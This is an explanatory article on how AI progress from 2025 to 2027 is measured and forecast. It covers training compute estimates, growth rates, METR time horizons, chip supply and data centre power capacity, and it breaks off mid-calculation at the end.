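# The pace of AI progress from 2025 to 2027: computing power, AI agents, automated coding and the forecasts built on them

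## What is measured and how a trend becomes a forecast

AI progress is the growth in what artificial intelligence systems can do. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers track related quantities: the computation used to train models, the data centres and electricity that this requires, test scores, the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish on their own, and the share of software work they do. Several of these quantities have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate for years. Forecasters extend that growth to estimate when AI will reach a milestone, such as fully automating programming at a leading AI company. The measurements run to December 2026, and every figure for 2027 is a projection.

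Much of the evidence comes from a handful of small organisations. Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, keeps public databases on chips, data centres, training runs and model ability. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit led by the former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds forecasts from such measurements. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario from April 2025 that describes in dated episodes how superhuman AI might arrive. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year. Their median, the date by which they thought arrival as likely as not, was somewhat later.

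### The chain from money to AI research

Forecasts of this kind assume a chain of causes that starts with money. An AI company spends it on AI chips and on the data centres and power needed to run them. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* explains that most of the calculations in training and running a model can be done in parallel, which AI chips do much better than ordinary processors. More chips allow larger training runs, in which a model's internal settings adjust to huge amounts of data, and more experiments with new methods. Larger runs and better methods produce more capable models, which can complete longer tasks, including some tasks in AI research.

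Two feedback loops connect the end of this chain to its start. In the customer loop, better models earn more revenue, which buys more computing power, a cycle that Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likens to a flywheel. In the research loop, AI does part of the research, so the next model comes sooner and can do a larger part. The customer loop may be enough to keep an existing trend going, but the research loop could make the trend steeper, which is why forecasters argue about it so much. When the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median date for automated coding three to five years later, most of the shift came from a more careful treatment of the research loop.

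### Inputs

The evidence falls into three kinds: inputs, measured ability and effects. Inputs are the easiest to count. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Kokotajlo and colleagues put this at 3 × 10²³ for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for its successor GPT-4, a rise of nearly two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

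AI chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's peak, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic, and useful output can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a recent one-year rise of 4.6-fold in the capacity to run AI agents, compared with 2.6-fold in computing capacity.

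The computing capacity a company owns can also differ from what it uses to develop AI. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the capacity they use, while much of what Google owns goes to outside customers or to parts of Google other than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Developers also use some of their capacity to serve users. The capacity they use for experiments and training, called R&D compute, matters most for the next model.

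Algorithmic progress means improvements that reach the same ability with less computation, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from such improvements. If a developer uses five times as many operations as before, with methods that need only a third as many for the same result, effective compute rises fifteenfold. The concept is less solid than this arithmetic suggests, because what counts as "the same result" depends on how ability is measured, which makes effective compute partly a measure of output. The AI Futures Project itself has come to doubt that a single figure for training compute is still enough to determine how capable a model is.

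### Measured ability

Ability is what a system can do under test conditions. It is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, the score no longer distinguishes between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much like the statistics used to compare pupils who sat different school exams. An ECI value is an abstract number, but Epoch AI publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular tests. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

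METR measures AI agents in a more natural unit, the time a human expert needs to do a task. An agent is a system that uses tools over many steps to finish a task with little human direction. It consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes results back to it. A coding agent is an agent that writes, runs and corrects software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't show how long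 the agent works.

### Effects

Effects are what happens when people use the systems: how many use them, what they pay and how much faster the work goes. The effect that matters most for the research loop is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, and an uplift of 2 means engineers work twice as fast.

AI can speed up work much more than it increases the work's value. An engineer who finishes a minor tool in an hour instead of a day has worked much faster, but has added little value if nobody would have paid for a day's work on it. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI users. It regards surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. Records of real use are plentiful and cheap to collect, but the people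 who adopt a tool and the tasks they use it for are seldom typical. Revenue seems a firmer measure because it is a sum of money, but Todd notes that the price of AI can differ from its value and is most likely to fall below it, because competition from freely available models is fierce.

Two milestones that forecasters use are effects in this sense. A leading AI company reaches the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone when it would rather give up its human programmers than its coding AI. It reaches the project's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when it would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. The second milestone requires much more, because research also involves choosing directions, picking experiments and learning the right thing from their results, which the field calls research taste.

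### Why one trend need not carry over to the next

Growth rates differ even among the inputs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at 5× a year and that of newly sold chip capacity at 2.5×. Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if developers run training for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips for each run, but neither can increase indefinitely.

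A model's ability depends on the type of training as well as the amount. Benchmark trends steepened in 2024. In the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo favours the explanation that companies then began to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. On this account the boost is temporary, because once reinforcement learning takes up most of a training budget, it can grow no faster than the budget does. The same trend line could also mark the start of a lasting acceleration, which Kokotajlo thinks is unlikely but still plausible.

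Most of the controversy concerns the step from ability to effects. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria that a computer can check, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its human testers start without background knowledge, as a new hire or freelancer would. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can therefore match a newcomer's day of work on a well-defined problem. This is much less than matching an experienced employee's day of work with colleagues on a poorly defined one. METR has also added tasks that call for judgement, in which models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. The test was small, but automated AI research would require a similar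 skill.

Bottlenecks can also limit how much faster coding raises total output. A researcher who spends half the week writing code and half on other work would get twice as much done if AI made the coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, but no further improvement in coding would help. A personal analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, which some colleagues dispute, starts from the same principle that faster coding cannot raise total output past a fixed limit when the other work is a strict bottleneck. How strict the bottleneck is in an actual AI company is an empirical question. People can also hand other parts of the work to AI, or move to projects that need more code and less of everything else.

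The last link is the hardest to observe from outside. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

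### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Writers express the rate in three ways, and the growth of training compute, 5× a year, shows how to move between them. The doubling time is the number of months in which the quantity doubles:

12 × log 2 ÷ log 5 = 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699 ≈ 5.2 months.

Growth of 5× a year is the same rate as a doubling every 5.2 months or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The number of orders of magnitude a year is the base-ten logarithm of the yearly factor, and log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7. At that rate, a quantity grows 10,000-fold in a little under six years.

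Small differences in doubling time become large ones within two years:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 10.8× | 1.03 | 116× |
| 4 months | 8× | 0.90 | 64× |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | 25× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 0.52 | 10.8× |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 0.40 | 6.3× |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. A forecast depends heavily on which period's trend it extends. If the horizon doubled every seven months, an agent that started at eight hours would reach about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks, after two years. If it doubled every four months, the agent would reach 512 hours, or about three working months.

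Some indices, including the ECI, rise in a straight line instead. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, so exponential growth in effective compute appears as steady growth in the ECI, not as a sign of slower progress.

### From a growth rate to a date

To forecast the date of a milestone, a forecaster picks a trend, decides what value would correspond to the milestone, and calculates how long the trend will take to reach it. With steady exponential growth, the waiting time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings remaining. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, which is almost four years at seven months each and a little over two years at four months each. Errors in the starting value affect the date less than errors in the doubling time. If today's true value is half the measured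 one, the forecast date moves one doubling time later.

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the slope of the trend. Kokotajlo wonders whether an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one month or of a hundred years. The gap between them is a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, which would take three and a half years at the faster pace and six at the slower. With the other settings of the AI Futures Project's model held fixed, Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder was 2034 under a purely exponential trend, and a doubling time of about four months moved it up to 2030.

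Extending a trend also assumes that its rate won't change. Limits on chip production, investment or energy would slow it, and AI that speeds up AI research would accelerate it. Forecasters account for this by modelling the causes and running the model many times with different assumptions, which produces a range of dates. To judge how far to trust a trend, the AI Futures Project borrows the rule of thumb that a trend can be expected to last about as long as it already has. By that rule, several years of data support a projection to the end of 2027 much better than one to 2040.

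Forecasters can also predict dates by writing a scenario that sets out what they expect to happen and when. They later compare it with actual events to calculate a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events keep to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 if they move half as fast. At a multiplier of 0.75, an event that the scenario places 24 months after its start would come after 32 months, provided that the pace stays constant and events happen in the same order.

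Since its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project has given dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government halted large training runs, or a company paused its own, the milestones would come later, but the delay would not show that the forecasters had misread the trend.

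## Growth in training compute

Training compute has one of the longest records among the trends that forecasters use, but the developers of leading models seldom publish how much they used. Outsiders estimate it from what developers disclose about their chips and models, or from test scores, so the estimates behind the trend vary widely in quality.

### Estimating a single run

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One starts from the hardware:

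training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak performance that is actually used, is typically 30–50% in large training runs and always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100, an older NVIDIA chip that can perform at most 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the training compute was 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

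The other method counts the arithmetic. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so that

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

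Repeated tokens count each time they are used in training. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to training on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI prefers to calculate compute from parameters and tokens when it has both numbers, because this requires no guess about utilisation.

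If a developer discloses too little for either calculation, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then reads off the compute that would match the other model's score. On models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because this extra computation also raises their scores.

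A model's training compute can remain very uncertain, as with Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX) released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Separately, Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million hours of H100 time, which would have cost about $490 million at rental prices. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, so at full speed these hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The published estimate therefore implies a utilisation of 57%, whereas the usual utilisation of 30–50% would give only 2.6–4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Faster, less precise arithmetic could explain the difference, but so could an error in the number of hours. Epoch AI based the hours on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up, and it says xAI's statements are often vague.

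The type of training adds to the uncertainty, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate long answers, which uses less of the chips' capacity than pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reports that the company used its cluster of 200,000 chips for reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that utilisation at two Chinese companies was 5–20% in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training. If xAI had split Grok 4's chip time equally between the two, with 12% utilisation in reinforcement learning and 40% in pre-training, the total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half the published figure.

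In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though larger runs have very probably followed it. An informal guess for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a mid-2026 model, is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but it is based on the hardware Anthropic probably had, not on company disclosures about the run.

### A trend of 5× a year

Errors of a factor of two or three in estimates of training compute matter less for the trend than for any one model, because the largest runs have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. This estimate covers only models that ranked among the five largest when they came out.

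In 2024 Epoch AI checked such rates against known models. It started from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and calculated what steady growth would have predicted for the largest models of 2023:

| Model | At 4× a year | At 5× a year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The fit is good, but the test was easier than it looks because the data used to estimate the two rates included these models. A forecaster in 2020 with only the earlier data would have had to choose between growth rates of roughly 3× and 7× a year.

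Grok 4, a later model, used an estimated 1,700 or so times as much training compute as GPT-3. The two models are just over five years and one month apart, so this is growth of 4.3× a year, which is within the interval but towards its lower end. If the guess for Mythos 5 is right, the average since GPT-3 falls to about 4× a year.

Epoch AI also broke down the growth since 2018 into number of chips, length of training runs and chip speed, using the ten largest models at any time. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69× a year, the length of runs 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. On a logarithmic scale, additional chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a quarter. The three rates multiply to 3.6×, less than the 4.2× estimated for training compute over the same period, because many models are missing data on one or more of the factors. Among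 the five largest models, additional chips account for nearly half of the growth. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had data on it.

Much of this growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training runs has been growing 3.5× a year, while the performance a dollar buys has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2× a year, close to the trend in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth would then come from bigger budgets and one quarter from more performance per dollar.

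### How long a run can usefully last

Longer runs can't contribute a third of the growth indefinitely. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has to decide when to begin training. An earlier start allows a longer run, but commits the developer to older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the effective compute of a run of length *L* is proportional to

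*L* × e^(−*gL*),

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic progress is worth 3× a year and that chips offer 1.35× more performance per dollar each year. Together this is about 4.05× a year, so *g* = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. Beyond that, the developer would have done better to wait and start later. Faster progress shortens the useful length: if methods improved 6× a year, the same formula would give less than six months.

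Training times for leading language models have grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, judging by the 38 models with usable data. At this rate, they would reach the limit on training time in May 2027. The 90% interval for that date is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029, partly because the limit could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months. If training times stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, growth in training compute would drop from 5× a year to about 3.6×.

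Developers could compensate by training on more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says in *GPT 4.5* that the company had to use several clusters to train GPT-4.5 because no single one had enough computing power. Epoch AI also thinks that engineers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way, so an expanding budget is no longer a strong reason to delay the start.

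### GPT-5 and the models since

In 2025 the best models no longer came from the largest training runs. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Previously, each new generation of GPT models had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

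Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to changes in post-training, the phase after pre-training in which developers refine a model, partly by reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made increasing post-training compute at least as useful as increasing pre-training compute by the same proportion. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance. A model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could then be trained with $20 million and $2 million.

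Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 should have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training a larger model requires more experiments, slower test runs and high-quality training data that takes months to prepare. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. The company therefore scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI inferred this from outside OpenAI, but it fits what other companies did. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant 56 times. The 5× trend continued because it follows the largest training runs, some of which, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, produced models that were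 not clearly better than their rivals.

Epoch AI expected the detour to be short. On one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and the budget limit that Kokotajlo points to would then apply. xAI seems to have reached that point early. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that a shortage of good text or of suitable practice tasks could hold training back.

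The final training run is also a small part of a company's computing. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on R&D compute, which also covers experiments, generating artificial training data and models that are never released. Final runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. The shares were 12% and 23% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. Final runs' share of operations could be higher than their share of spending, since experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose to about $9 billion in 2025, the year it released a flagship model with a smaller final run. Training compute can thus fall while the effort behind a model grows, which is one reason R&D compute is considered as a rival explanation when progress speeds up.

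The definition of training compute is becoming less clear. If a company uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is debatable whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

Little public data exists on the compute used to train recent models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that had probably taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It gave no estimate for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It labelled its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative, which in its database means that the true value could be 31 times higher or lower. It estimated GPT-4.5's training compute from test scores at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times that of GPT-4. Tootoonchian described the aim for GPT-4.5 as another tenfold jump. If he meant compute, Epoch AI's estimate is about three times too low.

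Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that it has limited data on leading companies' unpublished training runs since early 2025. The 5× rate for 2025 and 2026 is therefore more an extrapolation that no data contradicts than a measurement. Forecasters have the same difficulty. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a single model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. If the developers don't disclose how much compute they used, the organisers will accept Epoch AI's estimate, even a speculative one.

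A developer's hardware gives a rough upper limit on the size of its training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had used about half of that year's compute for R&D. Half of those chips, or 850,000 H100-equivalents, running for three months at 40% utilisation would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. OpenAI would have had to stop nearly all its experiments for a run that large, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP was clearly feasible by 2026.

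### Chip supply and the labs' share of it

Newly sold chip capacity has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for NVIDIA's H100. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, has recently grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power Broadcom shipped doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor in one unit), not the supply of processors.

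The 2.5× figure is the growth in sales of new chips. The installed stock, which includes both new chips and those already in use, roughly tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were running, depending on how long installation takes.

The leading labs grew faster. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, a 17-fold increase over the two years. Epoch AI estimates what five labs were using at the end of 2025:

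| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The total is 6.1 million, or about 38% of the world's running capacity if that capacity is 16 million. The rest served smaller developers, freely available models and older uses such as social media recommendation systems. Labs can therefore grow faster than the chip supply for some time by taking over capacity that others use now. In 2026, for example, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, according to Epoch AI. Their capacity should grow faster than their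 spending because chips keep getting cheaper.

This can't continue for long, as a calculation by Epoch AI shows. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. If all five labs together started at 38% and grew at the same rate, they would need the entire world supply in less than three and a half years. Well before then, the labs' growth would have to slow towards that of chip production.

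Production would have to accelerate to prevent this. Epoch AI calculates that, even allowing for better chips, growth of 4× a year would then require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double annually. That investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Some forecasters expect this, but it would have to happen within a few years for the trend to continue.

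Borrowing is a less likely obstacle, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, which the company announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have provided nearly $50 billion of debt for it. The largest deal supplied $34.5 billion for Google's chips, and Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection at 8.5% interest, while most of the protected debt carried 5.75%. This is good evidence that a fast-growing lab can borrow far more than its annual revenue, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because the suppliers who took on part of the risk also profit from the sales. Money alone also doesn't quickly relieve a shortage of chips. By May 2026,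 the price of an hour of chip time had risen about 30% that year.

The compute used in a single training run can still grow faster than its developer's total capacity. A company that uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs could raise that share by running fewer experiments, but it would lose some of the research that improves the next model. Progress would also continue if compute grew more slowly. Even with flat investment, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, the chips would improve, and researchers could keep finding better methods with the compute they had.

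The squeeze on the labs' share would mainly matter after 2027, while the limit on run length could take effect during that year. If training compute grew 5× a year from the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest run would use about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. At 3.6× a year, the rate without longer runs, it would use about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The difference equals about half a year of growth on the 5× trend and is smaller than the uncertainty about how much compute Grok 4 itself required.

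## Data centres and electric power

AI chips need electricity to run and cooling to remove their heat, so a data centre's power capacity limits how much computation it can perform. Large sites take about two years to build and are visible from space, which gives forecasters early evidence of how much computing power will be available in 2027.

### From megawatts to computation

The most useful measure of a site's size is its IT power, the most electricity that its computing equipment can draw. This equipment includes ordinary processors, memory and networking as well as the AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates chips to power with two formulas:

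IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14

total facility power = IT power × 1.2 to 1.4

The factor of 1.14 allows for computing equipment outside the AI servers. The second factor covers cooling, lighting and losses in power supplies. By default, Epoch AI uses 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. A data centre that can draw one gigawatt (GW) in total therefore has about 710 to 830 megawatts (MW) for computing, so it matters whether a company that announces a gigawatt means total power or computing power.

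The number of H100-equivalents that a gigawatt supports depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* covers SpaceXAI's largest site, in Memphis, Tennessee. The site's first cluster had about 110,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips, from the Blackwell generation. The company's stock-market filing lists their power as about 210 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power. The chips are equivalent to 278,000 H100s, so a gigawatt of IT power supports about 1.16 million H100-equivalents.

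SpaceXAI's first Memphis site provides an estimate for the older generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives the site 276,000 H100-equivalents on 340 MW, from a mix of H100s, the similar H200s and some Blackwell chips. In February 2025 it had 200,000 H100-equivalents. If the other 76,000 are Blackwell chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, they use about 65 MW, which leaves 275 MW for the older chips, or about 0.73 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. OpenAI's average falls between the figures for the two generations. It had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 0.9 million per gigawatt.

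A Blackwell chip and its share of the other equipment draw about 2.2 kilowatts, compared with 1.4 for an older chip, but the newer chip performs 2.5 times as many operations. Smaller transistors and denser designs use less energy per operation. Amazon's own chips are also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* implies 0.75 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt for the Trainium2 chips now in Indiana and 1.05 million for the Trainium3 chips that Epoch AI expects there in 2028.

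Computing capacity can grow faster than power because computation per watt is increasing. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the power record at ten months. At these rates, capacity grows 3.3× a year and power 2.3×, so computation per watt grows about 1.4× a year.

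### How outsiders measure a site

Few owners publish the capacity of their data centres, but it can be estimated from the cooling equipment, which is hard to hide. Epoch AI buys high-resolution satellite images, counts the cooling units and their fans, and uses the specifications of hundreds of similar products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The flow of cooling water given in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

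Permits also help show what a company plans to build. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners normally need an air quality permit, which reveals how many generators there are and how powerful each is. Building permits can contain floor plans and completion dates. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

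Estimating power from cooling equipment can go badly wrong when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI initially mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans. Overall, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

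In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The 99 sites it tracked at the end of November had a combined IT power capacity of 15.7 GW, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. Their average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, because some equipment is idle or under maintenance.

### The largest sites

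These are Epoch AI's estimates for the largest known sites at the end of November 2026, together with two that should overtake most of them:

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million | 1.82 million, February 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million | complete |
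| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million | 1.75 million, March 2028 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million | 0.99 million, July 2027 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 million | complete |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 369 MW | 0.45 million | 4.5 million, May 2028 |
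| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | 0 | 0 | 3.7–4.1 million, January 2028 |

The figure for Colossus 2 is very recent. On 27 November, Epoch AI still put the site at 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. The range for Hyperion comes from two Epoch AI projections: 3.7 million H100-equivalents in its overview of trends, and 4.1 million on 1,632 MW in *Meta Hyperion*. The second projection implies 2.5 million per gigawatt, more than twice the Blackwell figure, so it depends on new, much more efficient chips arriving on time.

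Google spreads its capacity over many sites. The largest site operating in late November, Pryor (North), had about 640,000 H100-equivalents. In June, Epoch AI projected that another, Goodnight, would reach 2 million in October 2027. Sites outside the United States are generally smaller. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

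### What one site could train

A site's capacity gives an upper limit on the training runs it can host. If all 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 worked on one run for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) at 40% of peak speed, the 16-bit speed of the H100 would give

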